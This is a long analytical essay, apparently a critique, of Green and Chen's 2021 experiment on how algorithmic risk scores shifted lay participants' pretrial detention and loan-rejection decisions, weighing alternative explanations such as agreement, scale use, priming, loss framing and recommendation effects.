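Both defendants do better under the new criterion, but the one further below the crossing gains more, and the gap between them grows from 7 points to 10. The difference in risk behind this isn't only perceived, since 39.2% of the Black defendants and 30.6% of the white defendants in the sample had missed court or been arrested again. But arrests partly reflect where police patrol. Kelly Roberts Freeman, a researcher at the National Center for State Courts, made this point in GovTech's *Risk Assessment Algorithms Can Unfairly Impact Court Decisions*, a trade-press report on the experiment. She said a tool may correctly predict that someone will be arrested again because that person belongs to a group that the police watch closely.

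In Green and Chen's simulation, which isolates the criterion effect, the change in criterion cut the detention rate by 4.9 percentage points for white defendants and 3.0 points for Black defendants, widening the gap from 5.6 to 7.5 points. This widening is the 1.9% increase in racial disparity reported in the paper's abstract. The share of simulated decisions that matched the outcome rose from 57.7% to 60.4%.

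Someone who mainly wants fewer people in jail could reasonably call this an improvement. Green and Chen stress the wider gap, which is a fair objection if pretrial judges must also weigh equal treatment of the two groups. But the simulated gap between the modelled populations is under two points, and the models' average error for a single defendant was about 6 points.

How much each effect contributed is also less certain than the direction. In the simulation, the better estimates alone changed neither group's detention rate, so the criterion effect accounts for the entire fall. But under the regression coefficients, lowering a typical defendant's perceived risk from 40.6% to 38.9% would by itself cut detention by about two percentage points, which is most of the observed fall. The two results probably differ because the simulation's decision model also includes the facts of the case, which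 largely determine perceived risk and so leave less for perceived risk to explain.

### Loan decisions: a higher curve

In the loan setting, the two effects worked in opposite directions. Perceived risk fell by 14.2 points, but the observed rejection rate rose from 22.1% to 23.1%. The rise is not statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced it, but the fact that rejections did not fall still needs explaining.

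The pattern holds for individual applicants. Of those whose perceived risk fell, only 52.0% had a lower rejection rate when participants saw the score. Green and Chen fitted a straight line to the changes, with a slope of 0.42, and found that a 10-point fall in perceived risk went with a 2.8-point rise in the rejection rate. The line predicts a rejection rate about 7 points higher for an applicant whose perceived risk didn't change (2.8 + 10 × 0.42), and a lower rejection rate only if perceived risk fell by more than about 17 points.

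In the same comparison for defendants, detention fell for 59.3% of those whose perceived risk had fallen. This evidence is weaker because the typical pretrial change was smaller than the sampling error in the averages, so many of the apparent falls in perceived risk were probably noise.

The regression lines for loans are:

- without a score: log-odds of rejection = −4.15 + 0.60 × R
- with a score: log-odds of rejection = −3.41 + 0.65 × R

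For an applicant with a perceived default risk of 30%, the log-odds of rejection without a score are −4.15 + 1.80 = −2.35, or an 8.7% chance. With a score they are −3.41 + 1.95 = −1.46, or about 18.8%. A participant who had seen a score would therefore be more than twice as likely to reject this applicant as one who hadn't, even though both perceived the same risk.

Green and Chen summarize the difference as 2.09 times higher odds of rejection for participants with scores. That ratio strictly applies only at a perceived risk of 0%, where only the starting points of the lines matter. The line for participants with scores is also steeper by 0.05, which raises the ratio to about 2.4 at a perceived risk of 30%. But the standard error of that 0.05 is also 0.05, so the difference in slope may well be zero. It is safe to say that the odds of rejection at least doubled at the levels of perceived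 risk that most applicants had.

On the same lines, a typical applicant, whose perceived risk is the unaided average of 38.5%, has a 13.7% chance of rejection. If the score lowers his perceived risk to 24.3% and the criterion stays the same, that chance falls to 6.3%. Under the criterion of people who had seen scores, it rises back to 13.8%, so he is no more likely to get the loan even though he looks much safer.

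These percentages are well below the observed rejection rates of 22% and 23% because the regression adjusts for how strict each participant is. The published lines describe a participant of average strictness judging an average case, and that person's chance of rejecting an applicant differs from the average chance across all participants. For example, at a perceived risk of 30% without a score, a participant one standard deviation stricter than average has a 24% chance of rejecting the applicant, and one who is one standard deviation more lenient has a 3% chance. The average of those two chances is about 13%, while a participant of average strictness has an 8.7% chance.

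Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2015), in *A note on obtaining correct marginal predictions from a random intercepts model*, showed how much this can matter. They simulated patients grouped in medical centres and found that predictions for an average centre were too extreme when applied to patients in general, and that the error grew as the centres became more different from each other. An approximate correction worked well:

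log-odds across everyone ≈ log-odds for an average participant / √(1 + 0.346 × V)

V is the variance of the adjustments. For loans, Green and Chen's figures give 1.19² for participants, 0.90² for applicants and 0.29² for position in the sequence, or about 2.31 in total, so the log-odds have to be divided by about 1.34. At a perceived risk of 30%, this changes the 8.7% and 18.8% to roughly 15% and 25%, which leaves the gap at about ten points. The correction is only a rough guide here, because participants differed more than the centres did in any of Pavlou's simulations.

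The best-known loan figure, an 8.3% reduction in government aid, comes entirely from the simulation. The simulated rejection rates for 4,231 other applicants were:

| Simulated scenario | Rejected | Decisions that matched the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1: no score | 22.2% | 70.8% |
| 3: the score changes only the estimates | 14.9% | 75.6% |
| 4: the score changes the estimates and the criterion | 23.2% | 70.7% |

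The simulated difference of 8.3 percentage points, between 23.2% and 14.9%, amounts to about 350 simulated applicants who would have received a loan if the score had only improved the estimates. Observed approvals fell from 77.9% to 76.9%, and neither group of participants approved as many as 85% of the loans overall. Compared with having no tool at all, the simulated loss of aid is one point.

The simulated rates for Scenarios 1 and 4 are within a tenth of a point of the observed ones, which is reassuring, but the 14.9% can't be checked against observed data. The regression gives it some support, because with the correction above, its two criteria differ by about 8.5 points for an applicant at the average perceived risk of 24.3%. But both calculations use the same participants and assume that the people who decided perceived the same risks as the people who predicted.

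### Only the loan result is risk aversion

Green and Chen used the fitted lines to calculate the chance of a negative decision at each level of perceived risk, for a typical participant:

| Perceived risk | Detained, no score | Detained, score | Rejected, no score | Rejected, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 5% | 3% | 6% |
| 20% | 18% | 11% | 5% | 11% |
| 30% | 28% | 22% | 9% | 19% |
| 40% | 42% | 40% | 15% | 31% |
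| 50% | 56% | 61% | 24% | 46% |
| 60% | 70% | 79% | 36% | 62% |
| 80% | 89% | 95% | 65% | 85% |

Participants who saw scores rejected loans more often at every level of perceived risk, so they were more risk-averse in the strict sense. The lower rows for loans are close to extrapolation, because 97.3% of the risk estimates for applicants with scores were at 46% or below. The doubling in the upper rows has more support because nearly all the applicants are there.

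In the pretrial setting, risk scores made participants more sensitive to risk. Participants who saw the scores were more lenient towards defendants below a certain risk level and harsher towards those above it, and they detained fewer people overall. Summaries of the experiment tend to describe this imprecisely. In the abstract of a talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Chen called the change in both settings "increasing risk aversion". GovTech reported that the scores led to harsher decisions for Black defendants than for white ones, but didn't mention that detention fell for both groups.

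The distinction also matters for the civil rights groups' warning that scores would make judges harsher, which held in the pretrial setting only for defendants whom participants saw as high-risk. Green and Chen hypothesized more loosely that scores would make people more attentive to avoiding risk, and they said in advance that either a higher or a steeper curve would count as support. Both results fit this hypothesis, but because it allows either curve, a court or lending agency can't use it to predict which one will occur.

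Green and Chen say they don't know why the settings differed. They guess that people already think of pretrial decisions as being about risk, so the score amplified an existing habit, whereas people don't think of government loans that way, so the score introduced a new worry. The coefficients only partly support this guess. At the same perceived risk, participants without scores were much more likely to detain a defendant than to reject a loan (28% against 9% at a perceived risk of 30%). But their decisions were equally sensitive to perceived risk in both settings, with a slope of 0.60, which is odd if they were thinking about risk in only one. The settings also differed in how far the scores were from people's own estimates, so the subject matter isn't the only possible explanation.

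### The December 2019 pilot and the May 2020 retest

Green and Chen ran their trial in December 2019 and repeated it in May 2020, which gives some idea of how stable these responses are. Prediction quality was almost identical, at 0.751 and 0.753. In a model of how people formed their estimates, the only two statistically significant differences between the trials were that the May participants responded slightly less to earlier missed court dates and to earlier convictions. Green and Chen also fitted their decision model to all 8,070 decisions from the two trials, with extra terms for the date, and none of those terms was significant.

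Green and Chen conclude that the pandemic didn't distort the results and that the results are reproducible. The first conclusion seems right for the pretrial setting, given how closely the two sets of answers agreed. The second is weaker for the criterion effect. At 30 decisions each, the 8,070 decisions come from about 270 people, against roughly 780 who made pretrial decisions in the main experiment, so the comparison could miss a moderate difference between the trials. Green and Chen also don't report the score's effect on the criterion separately for each trial. Both trials used only defendants, so the loan result, which is the larger of the two and the only one that shows risk aversion, comes from a single run.

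## Whether the experiment proves a change of criterion

To conclude that the criterion changed, Green and Chen have to assume that the predictors' average estimate for a case is the risk the deciders perceived in it, that a line fitted to those averages describes the rule the deciders applied, and that only a new rule could have moved the line. Because participants were randomly assigned, any systematic difference between the groups comes from the scores, but the scores could have moved the line without changing the deciders' rule. No outside team seems to have replicated the experiment or reanalysed its data, so for now readers can check the conclusion only against the paper's own figures.

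### Four explanations and the replies to them

Scores might change decisions by making people surer of their estimates instead of more worried about risk. A judge who hesitates to jail someone on a hunch may do it on a firm figure. Green and Chen answer that confidence should push decisions towards both extremes, with fewer rejections at low risk and more at high risk. The pretrial curve changed that way, but loan rejections rose at every level of perceived risk. At a perceived risk of 0%, the fitted chance of rejection doubled from 1.6% to 3.2%, which greater certainty that an applicant will repay would not easily explain. Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 7 at the end, and the scores made no significant difference to those ratings for deciders or predictors in either setting (the smallest p-value was 0.21).

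The argument against confidence as an explanation works well for loans, but less well for defendants. Green and Chen reason that since confidence can't explain the loan curve, it probably doesn't explain the pretrial one, but the two curves changed in different ways and may have different causes. The survey question was also a crude measure, asked once and with no reward for a careful answer. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) describes a better method and tests it on 118 people in California. Each person states a probability, then chooses between being paid based on that answer and taking a gamble with the same payoff and a known chance of winning. People who trust their estimate choose to be paid on it even when the gamble has a fairly good chance of winning.

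Green and Chen add that greater confidence in the risk estimate would also count as a change of criterion, because perceived risk would still determine more decisions. They are right under the definition of a criterion effect. But someone who objects to software changing judges' values may not object to judges relying more on an estimate they have reason to trust.

Deciders and predictors may also have perceived different risks, since the bonus gave only predictors a reason to take the score seriously. Green and Chen accept that the scores may have influenced deciders less, but say this can't explain the loan result. Almost half of the applicants who looked safer to predictors with scores were rejected more often by deciders with scores. Perceived risk could explain this only if deciders raised their estimates where predictors lowered theirs.

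The scores may not be why some applicants were rejected more often in the group that saw them. Each applicant received only about 40 decisions from each group, and with rejection rates near 22%, chance alone typically produces a difference of about 9 percentage points between the groups. If deciders had ignored the scores, about half of the applicants would still have had a higher rejection rate in the group with scores. The slope of 0.42 between changes in perceived risk and changes in rejection is better evidence that deciders used the scores, because it shows that applicants whose perceived risk fell more also tended to do better with the deciders.

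Other evidence also shows that the form of the question matters. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) examined an experiment on predicting re-arrest and found that participants who gave a probability performed better overall than those who gave a yes-or-no answer. Giving a probability may make people think harder, in which case Green and Chen's predictors are an imperfect stand-in for their deciders. Or a yes-or-no answer may just convey less of what people know.

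Random noise is easier to dismiss. Green and Chen point out that noise would not produce a statistically significant fall in detention, or make changes in decisions follow changes in perceived risk, as they did in both settings. The loan curve is also evidence against noise, because it became slightly steeper, while coin flips would have flattened it by ignoring perceived risk. Noise could still have produced roughly the actual rejection rate. If a quarter of the decisions with scores had been coin flips, rejections would have risen from the 14.9% that the simulation expected to about 24%, close to the actual figure.

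Finally, the scores might have changed how people valued something other than risk, for instance by making a home-improvement loan seem less worthwhile. Green and Chen see little reason why an estimate of default risk would do this on the scale required, but offer no data. They hardly need data to rule this out, because a fall in C, the good that a rejected loan would have done, would itself be a change of criterion.

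### If scores make people agree

Green and Chen don't discuss the next three objections. The calculations for them use the paper's published figures but are not the paper's own.

The regression gives everyone who decides a case the same perceived risk, the predictors' average, but their estimates would have differed. Suppose that every participant detains anyone they rate above 45%, with or without a score, and that individual estimates are scattered around the average with a standard deviation of 22 points. A defendant with an average rating of 30% then has a 25% chance of detention. If seeing the score brings the estimates closer together, reducing the standard deviation to 15 points, that chance falls to 16% even though the threshold is unchanged.

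| Average perceived risk | Fixed threshold, spread of 22 points | Fixed threshold, spread of 15 points | Experiment, no score | Experiment, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13% | 5% | 18% | 11% |
| 30% | 25% | 16% | 28% | 22% |
| 40% | 41% | 37% | 42% | 40% |
| 50% | 59% | 63% | 56% | 61% |
| 60% | 75% | 84% | 70% | 79% |
| 80% | 94% | 99% | 89% | 95% |

Nobody's threshold changes in the two invented columns, yet the curve steepens about as much as it did in the experiment. The assumption about agreement is plausible, because if everyone moves a third of the way from their own estimate towards the same score, a spread of 22 points shrinks to about 15.

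If the threshold is fixed, the two curves should also cross there, so the perceived risk at which a typical participant detains half of the defendants should be the same with and without scores. Based on the published pretrial coefficients, it is 45.7% without a score and 44.6% with one.

*Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups* (Allison, 1999) shows that coefficients in a logistic regression depend partly on residual variation, which is the variation in decisions caused by factors outside the model. A group with less residual variation gets larger coefficients, even if the measured factor matters equally to both groups. In the pretrial experiment, disagreement between participants about a defendant's risk is part of the residual variation, because the model contains only the average.

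The table makes the objection look a little stronger than it is. It is calculated as if participants treat the same defendant differently only because they estimate his risk differently, but they may also disagree about how bad jail would be for him or read his profile carelessly. A slope of 0.60 means that the residual variation has about the same effect as errors in perceived risk with a standard deviation of 30 points, and a slope of 0.87 corresponds to 21 points. If the scores reduce only the variation that comes from differing estimates, the spread of those estimates would have to fall from about 27 points to about 16 to produce the whole change. Some people also guess high on every case, and the regression's adjustment for each participant already removes the effect of that tendency, which leaves less disagreement for the scores to reduce.

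Agreement probably accounts for some of the steeper pretrial curve, and could account for all of it if the scores brought estimates much closer together. Green and Chen report an average spread of 21.85 points, but they don't separate people with scores from people without them. That average is consistent with a fall from 27 to 16, and also with no fall.

Defendants would see the same results whether or not the score changed participants' priorities. But if participants were still weighing risk against liberty as they had before, the claim that the score changed public policy by changing their priorities would fail for the pretrial setting.

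### Whether people believed the numbers they gave

Agreement can't explain the loan result, because the slope hardly changed. The perceived risk at which a typical participant rejects half of the applicants fell from 69.2% to 52.5%. This looks like a real change in the threshold, though it may instead reflect a flaw in the measure of perceived risk.

Without scores, participants rated the average loan applicant nearly as risky as the average defendant (38.5% and 40.6%), although the defendants had bad outcomes more than twice as often. People who don't know how common an event is may pick a number somewhat below the middle of the scale. A participant could then enter 40% for an applicant he thinks will almost certainly repay. The loan tool was trained on loans of which 16.8% defaulted, so its typical score is low. After seeing a few scores, he would learn which numbers are normal for these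 loans and lower his own answers. Participants who made decisions never entered a number, so their opinion of the applicants may not have changed.

Overstated predictions could explain the loan result. Participants with scores rejected an applicant they saw as a 24.3% risk about as often as participants without scores rejected one they saw as a 38.7% risk. If predictors without scores reported risks 14 points higher than they believed, the two groups had the same criterion at that point, and the loan experiment doesn't show a change of criterion. If they reported risks 7 points higher than they believed, the odds of rejection at the average perceived risk were about 1.6 times higher with scores, instead of 2.4 times.

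The accuracy bonus was supposed to prevent this by rewarding honest reporting, but it came to at most $1 for 40 predictions, or 2.5 cents each. If the bonus rose in proportion to the accuracy score, a participant who believed 20% and entered 40% lost a tenth of a cent on average, which is too little to overcome even a small habit in how people answer.

The 0.42 slope is evidence against the objection, because it shows that deciders responded to the scores too. If the scores had changed only how predictors used the percentage scale, applicants whose estimates fell furthest would have had no particular advantage with deciders. But the slope comes from differences between applicants, so an overstatement that applied equally to all 300 would leave it unchanged. The slope therefore rules out the extreme version of the objection, in which deciders' opinions didn't move at all, but the scores may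 still have changed some opinions and also corrected a general habit of giving high numbers.

Psychologists have a similar dispute about anchoring, the tendency of estimates to drift towards a number that people have just seen. According to the scale distortion theory, the number changes how people use the scale but not their impression of the object. *Anchoring without scale distortion* (Bahník, 2021) tested this by having participants compare each of thirteen objects with its own random number, all on one scale. If each number distorted the scale only briefly, the next one should have overridden it. Later estimates still followed the number paired with each object, and the last number seen made little difference. This is evidence against a brief distortion of the scale. It is less informative about the loan experiment, where participants could have formed a lasting and correct belief that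 defaults are uncommon.

Green and Chen's finding that scores make people reject more loans at the same perceived risk therefore depends heavily on whether the deciders really believed the 38.5% figure. They may well have, since laypeople have little reason to know how often home-improvement loans fail, and many would guess too high. But the experiment did not independently measure their beliefs.

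### Sampling error in the averages

The predictors' averages have a standard error of 5.21 points, and this random error flattens a regression line. If it flattened the pretrial line for decisions made without scores more than the line for decisions made with them, the scores could appear to have made people more sensitive to risk when they hadn't.

The effect is too small for that. The observed slope is roughly the true slope multiplied by

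V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of true perceived risk across defendants and E is the variance of the error, here 5.21² or about 27. An earlier missed court date added 28 points to perceived risk without a score, and 31.7% of the defendants had one. That fact alone gives perceived risk a standard deviation of about 13 points, so V is at least 167 or so. The multiplier is then about 0.86, and the true slope without a score would be about 0.70 instead of 0.60. If estimates without scores had a spread of 27 points, as the agreement objection requires, the multiplier would be about 0.80 and the true slope about 0.75. Both are well short of 0.87, even with no correction to the slope for people who saw scores, which sampling error must have flattened too.

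Sampling error probably matters more for loans, because participants without scores saw little difference between applicants. Even an exceptional credit score lowered perceived risk by only about 9 points. But correcting for this error would make the criterion effect larger, because a steeper true line would predict even fewer rejections when perceived risk falls to 24.3%, and rejections didn't fall. A more serious problem is that few applicants can have looked like a 24% risk to people without scores, so the estimate of the criterion those people would have applied there mostly comes from extending the line beyond the data.

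Sampling error does undermine one of Green and Chen's other arguments. They take the slopes relating changes in decisions to changes in perceived risk, 0.23 for defendants and 0.42 for loans, as signs that decisions respond only weakly to predictions. Their reported effect sizes imply that the changes in perceived risk had standard deviations of about 8.4 and 9.2 points. The sampling error in a difference between two averages is about 7.4 points, so most of the variation in these changes is noise. Correcting for the noise raises both slopes to around 1. The correction is rough, and a slightly different error would change it a lot, but this much noise would produce slopes well below 1 even if deciders had responded fully.

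### Decisions with no correct answer

Nobody told the deciders how much a missed hearing should count against a month in jail, and they earned the same whatever they chose.

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can't call a decision flawed unless participants had enough information to work out the best one. Participants need to know the possible actions and outcomes, how the information on the screen relates to the outcomes, and how each action is scored under each outcome. Researchers should then judge a choice by the score it could be expected to earn when it was made. Someone who takes an umbrella because rain is likely hasn't made a mistake if the day stays dry.

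Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. All 39 studies to which their standard applied drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 gave participants a well-defined problem in at least one condition. *Disparate Interactions*, the 2019 experiment on risk estimates, was one of the 10, although Hullman and colleagues note that it analysed the answers with a different rule from the one it used to reward them. The 2021 experiment is outside their sample. Its predictors had a similar task, but its deciders had no scoring rule that favoured any answer.

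Participants in the 2021 experiment were never told that matching the outcome was the goal. This limits what the results can support, but doesn't undermine the main claim. According to Hullman and colleagues, a properly randomised experiment without a stated scoring rule can still show that a tool changed decisions, but not that it made them worse. The slight fall in loan decisions that matched the outcome is therefore not evidence of poorer judgment. To call the loan result harmful, Green and Chen have to appeal to the purposes of public lending, as they do.

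The missing scoring rule also leaves it unclear why participants became stricter on loans. Participants without a stated goal have to guess one, as Hullman and colleagues stress, and they may guess differently. Showing a risk score could hint that the researchers care mainly about risk. Participants may then have become stricter because they revised their idea of the task, while their own view of what matters stayed the same. The experiment can't rule this out. But a judge who finds that her court has bought a risk tool gets a similar hint about what the court wants, so in practice the hint might be one of the ways a score changes decisions.

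Researchers could give deciders a fixed penalty for each outcome, say 100 for releasing a defendant who absconds and 40 for any detention. The correct choice would then be to detain anyone whose risk of absconding is above 40%, and researchers could measure departures from that threshold. But that experiment would test how well people apply values they were given, and the dispute is about whether scores change people's own values. Hullman and colleagues accept that some researchers want to study the values people bring to a decision, and ask only that those researchers describe the values without grading the decisions.

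### An experiment that would settle it

Green and Chen could partly answer the agreement objection by publishing the spread of predictions separately for people with and without scores. If the two spreads are similar, the objection fails. If the spread is a third smaller with scores, the pretrial result is in doubt. A statistician could also refit the decisions with a model that allows residual variation to differ between groups. *Using Heterogeneous Choice Models To Compare Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups* (2009) describes this approach. But if perceived risk is the only measured factor, the model can't separate a larger weight on risk from a fall in residual variation. It needs at least one other fact about the defendant whose weight can be assumed not to change with the score.

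Resolving the remaining doubts would require new data, above all a risk estimate from each person who decides. Participants could be asked for estimates after their last decision, without advance notice, so that the question does not draw their attention to risk while they decide. They would decide 30 cases, with or without scores, and then estimate the risk in 20 cases, ten of which they had already decided. With the roughly 780 pretrial participants of the 2021 experiment, this would yield about 7,800 decisions paired with the decider's own risk estimate.

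People might adjust those estimates to justify what they had decided. *One Step at a Time* (2020), a study of cooperation in groups, faced the same problem. It left questions about beliefs out of the main experiment to avoid contaminating it, put them to 24 other people, and warned that the answers might be rationalisations. The ten new cases provide a check. If people who jailed a defendant rate him as riskier than people who see him for the first time, and the two groups otherwise give similar estimates, the difference measures rationalisation.

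Paying people for accurate statements of their beliefs can distort the decisions those beliefs are about. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) studies how to prevent this. A surprise question about outcomes already on record should avoid the problem, because no earlier decision can raise the payment.

To address the doubt about the percentage scale, the researchers could tell half of the participants in every group how often such loans default. If predictors without scores then lowered their estimates from 38.5% to nearly 15%, while deciders without scores still rejected 22% of applicants, the original estimates would have had little to do with the decisions. Some participants could also bet instead of entering a percentage. They would choose between winning a prize if the applicant defaults and winning the same prize if a ball drawn from a bag of 100 is red. The number of red balls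 at which they switch would show their estimate.

The researchers would then compare people with and without scores whose own estimates match. If those with scores still detain fewer low-risk defendants and more high-risk ones, the steeper pretrial curve reflects a change of criterion. If the difference disappears, it came from agreement. For loans, the test is whether people with scores still reject more applicants when everyone knows the default rate.

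## Why seeing a number could change what people weigh

In the 2021 experiment, the pretrial curve became steeper and the loan curve rose. If this happened because people's criteria changed, something about the score must have changed them. Green and Chen point to research on attention and on how losses are worded. Others have proposed that a score works as a recommendation that has negative consequences for people who ignore it. Each mechanism would change decisions at the same perceived risk, but in a different way.

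Comparing them takes a slightly finer rule than the threshold C/H, which assumes that detention does the same harm whether or not the defendant would have caused trouble. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, a mathematical model of officials who receive algorithmic advice, count only the harm of mistakes. Let J be the harm of detaining someone who would have caused no trouble, and H the harm of releasing someone who does. At a perceived risk of p, a judge detains if p × H exceeds (1 − p) × J, or equivalently if

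p > J / (J + H)

With J at 40 and H at 60, the threshold is 40%. If H doubles to 120, the threshold falls to 25%. For loans, J is the harm of rejecting someone who would have repaid, and H is the harm of a default.

### Attention to danger

A score may change what people weigh simply by making them think about risk. Green and Chen cite experiments in which people who had just been prompted to think about risks became less willing to take them or to support others in taking them. Psychologists call this priming, meaning that a cue changes later behaviour, often without the person noticing.

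Some of the evidence comes from finance. In *Priming the Risk Attitudes of Professionals in Financial Decision Making*, Gilad and Kliger (2008) found that priming affected investment advisers at commercial banks and accountants more than it affected undergraduates. According to ScienceBlog's *Reading reports involving risk-taking affects financial decision making*, participants first read a story presented as a memory test. Some read about a person who took risks and made large profits, and others about a person who refused such risks and avoided large losses. Everyone then saw the same reports on an unnamed stock, and those who had read about successful risk-taking valued it more highly.

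These stories praised boldness or caution, whereas a risk score describes a danger in the particular case being decided. *Evidence for Countercyclical Risk Aversion* (Cohn, Engelmann and colleagues, 2015) came closer to that situation by asking financial professionals to imagine a stock market boom or a crash. Those who imagined a crash were more fearful and more risk-averse. Each participant had 200 Swiss francs and could invest any part of it, with an even chance of getting back two and a half times the amount invested or losing it all. A franc invested returned 1.25 francs on average, so holding money back was a sign of caution. The gap between the groups was 0.42 standard deviations, which means that about two-thirds of the boom group invested more than a typical person in the crash group. The study had no neutral group, so the crash may have made people more cautious or the boom may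 have made them bolder.

The effect has not replicated well in other groups. Koenig-Kersting and Trautmann, in *Countercyclical risk aversion*, gave the same boom and crash scenarios to students and found no effect on their investments. Alempaki, Starmer and Tufano (2019), in *On the priming of risk preferences*, ran four experiments with 1,939 people on Mechanical Turk and found no systematic effect. The first experiment had 294 participants, more than the 246 needed for a 95% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. Its material caused little fear, so the next three experiments used stronger material. Priming still didn't change how much risk people took, even where it changed their mood. Alempaki and colleagues leave open whether the original result was a fluke, an overestimate, or real but confined to professionals.

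Even where priming works, it may not affect practical decisions. In *Context moderates priming effects on financial risk taking*, an experiment with 120 people, a negative prime made participants more cautious about gambles but not about products such as pensions.

Green and Chen cite the strong effects of priming on financial professionals as a reason to expect that officials will behave like their lay participants. But they recruited those participants from Mechanical Turk, where Alempaki and colleagues found no priming. If priming affects financial professionals but not Mechanical Turk workers, it is a poor explanation of how Green and Chen's participants behaved.

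A risk score is an obvious cue, though. It appears beside every case and bears directly on the decision, so it could make people dwell on the danger without influencing them unconsciously. That would raise H for everyone and produce a higher curve. The loan result looks very much like this. The third column below shows how often participants without scores would have rejected applicants if they had counted a default as twice as harmful. Green and Chen did not make this calculation, but it uses their fitted line for those participants.

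| Perceived risk | Rejected, no score | Rejected, no score, if H doubled | Rejected, score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 4% | 6% |
| 20% | 5% | 10% | 11% |
| 30% | 9% | 20% | 19% |
| 40% | 15% | 33% | 31% |
| 50% | 24% | 46% | 46% |
| 60% | 36% | 59% | 62% |

The match is close, though halving J would give the same numbers. For defendants with a perceived risk of 20%, participants detained 18% without seeing scores and 11% when they saw them. An increase in H cannot explain this drop, because it cannot make a judge release more people.

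### Wording the risk as a loss

A 20% chance of default is the same forecast as an 80% chance of repayment, but people may react more strongly when it is stated as a chance of default. Both tools in the 2021 experiment gave the chance of the bad outcome, and pretrial tools do much the same. A judge in New Mexico could learn either that 63% of defendants who scored 4 came to court or that 37% did not.

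Green and Chen write that framing a decision around losses motivates people, including judges, to avoid those losses. They cite Rachlinski and Wistrich (2018) on how judges respond to gains and losses, and Scurich and John (2011) on how the framing of risk probabilities affects involuntary civil commitment, which is confinement for psychiatric treatment against a person's will. Civil commitment closely resembles pretrial detention, because in both an official weighs a person's liberty against a forecast of harm.

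Prospect theory, a standard account of how people depart from rational choice, gives one reason for the effect. People judge outcomes against a reference point, and a loss counts for more than an equal gain. If a lender's reference point is repayment, a default is a loss and counts as λ × H, where λ is how many times more a loss counts than an equal gain. A family's unrepaired roof is only a missed gain, so it still counts as J. When λ is 2, the weight on a default doubles and the loan curve rises as it does in the table.

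Loss framing therefore predicts the same higher curve as attention to danger. It explains the loan result equally well and fails to explain the defendant result for the same reason. It also fits Green and Chen's guess that the score introduced a new worry only in the loan setting, where a line about default presents a possible loss to someone who was thinking about home repairs.

Only the deciders who saw scores read this wording in each case, so any effect it had would appear as a change in their criterion.

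### A number against words

People may also give a consideration more weight because it is expressed as a number while others are described in words. Starr's worry about figures presented as science was a version of this idea. In the 2021 experiment, participants saw the risk of default as a percentage, but they read about the value of a repaired home only in a tutorial at the start.

The prediction depends on which considerations officials give less weight to when they see the number. If they give less weight to the general value of liberty or of public lending, which is the same in every case, J falls for everyone and the curve rises. If they instead give less weight to what is particular to a case, such as a defendant's job or children, they make fewer exceptions. They release more of the low-risk defendants they would have held for some other reason and detain more of the high-risk defendants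 they would have let go, so the curve steepens.

This mechanism could account for both results, but that is weak support, since a theory that allows for either curve is hard to refute. The explanation of the pretrial result is also somewhat strained. The profiles gave seven facts about a defendant, none of them about a job or a family, so participants had few particulars to neglect. The one they most plausibly neglected is the type of offence. Some people may want to hold a man accused of violence because of the accusation itself, whatever his risk, and seeing a number might lead them to give the accusation less weight. Green and Chen's simulation model let the weight on each fact change when a score appeared, so their data could be used to test whether the offence mattered less at the same perceived risk.

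Quantification also doesn't explain why a low number didn't help applicants more. At a perceived default risk of 10%, participants with scores rejected twice as many applicants as those without. If people gave information more weight just because it was a number, a 10% risk should have counted strongly in an applicant's favour.

### The score as a recommendation

McLaughlin and Spiess start from an official who treats advice partly as information and partly as a default action. When the tool recommends detention and the judge releases a defendant who then absconds, she suffers an extra personal cost, D, on top of the public harm H. When it recommends release and she detains a defendant who would have behaved, she suffers an extra cost, E, on top of J. Following the recommendation never incurs an extra cost, even if it turns out badly. Her threshold now depends on the recommendation:

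- if the tool recommends detention: J / (J + H + D)
- if the tool recommends release: (J + E) / (J + E + H)

With J at 40, H at 60, D at 60 and E at 40, the threshold is 40% without a tool, 25% after a recommendation to detain and 57% after a recommendation to release.

The judge can over-respond to a recommendation even when she estimates the risk correctly. Suppose she puts a defendant's risk at 30%, the tool recommends detention, and she correctly infers that the risk is 35%. Releasing him causes an average harm of 21 (0.35 × 60) and detaining him causes 26 (0.65 × 40), so the public would be better off if she released him. But a bad release against the tool's advice would be a loss of 120 to her instead of 60. Her average loss from releasing him is therefore 42 (0.35 × 120), which is more than 26, so she detains him. She has used the recommendation both as evidence about the defendant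 and as a reason to fear being wrong.

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that raising D or E makes officials follow the recommendation at least as often and never improves their decisions for the public. It can make those decisions worse, because an official who defers too readily stops using information that only she has. The effect is strongest in uncertain cases. A judge who knows what a defendant will do has no error to fear, so the extra penalty for a mistake doesn't affect her decision.

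They also show that advice can be worse than none, which could not happen if officials interpreted it correctly and did not mind departing from it. Suppose a judge correctly estimates that each of 100 defendants has a 30% risk. Without a tool, she releases them all, and the average harm is 100 × 0.3 × 60 = 1,800. A tool that adds no information then recommends detention for half of them, and she complies. The released half cause harm of 900 and the detained half suffer harm of 1,400, for a total of 2,300.

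Prospect theory can explain the extra costs. If the judge's reference point is the outcome the judge would have got by following the advice, loss aversion produces them, with D = (λ − 1) × H and E = (λ − 1) × J, where λ is the weight of a loss relative to an equal gain. The figures of 60 and 40 correspond to λ = 2, which means that losses count double.

All of this concerns tools that recommend an action. The tools in the 2021 experiment showed only a percentage, but McLaughlin and Spiess argue that people may read a recommendation into it, as when a doctor takes a high probability of disease as advice to order a test. They model this in two ways. In one version, the official treats any score above her own threshold as advice to detain and any score below it as advice to release, so the extra costs switch at that point. In the other, the extra cost of a bad release grows in proportion to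 the score, and the extra cost of a needless detention shrinks. With the same figures, the judge's threshold moves as follows:

| Score shown | Threshold if the advice switches at 40% | Threshold if the extra costs change gradually |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 54% |
| 30% | 57% | 47% |
| 50% | 25% | 40% |
| 70% | 25% | 34% |
| 90% | 25% | 28% |

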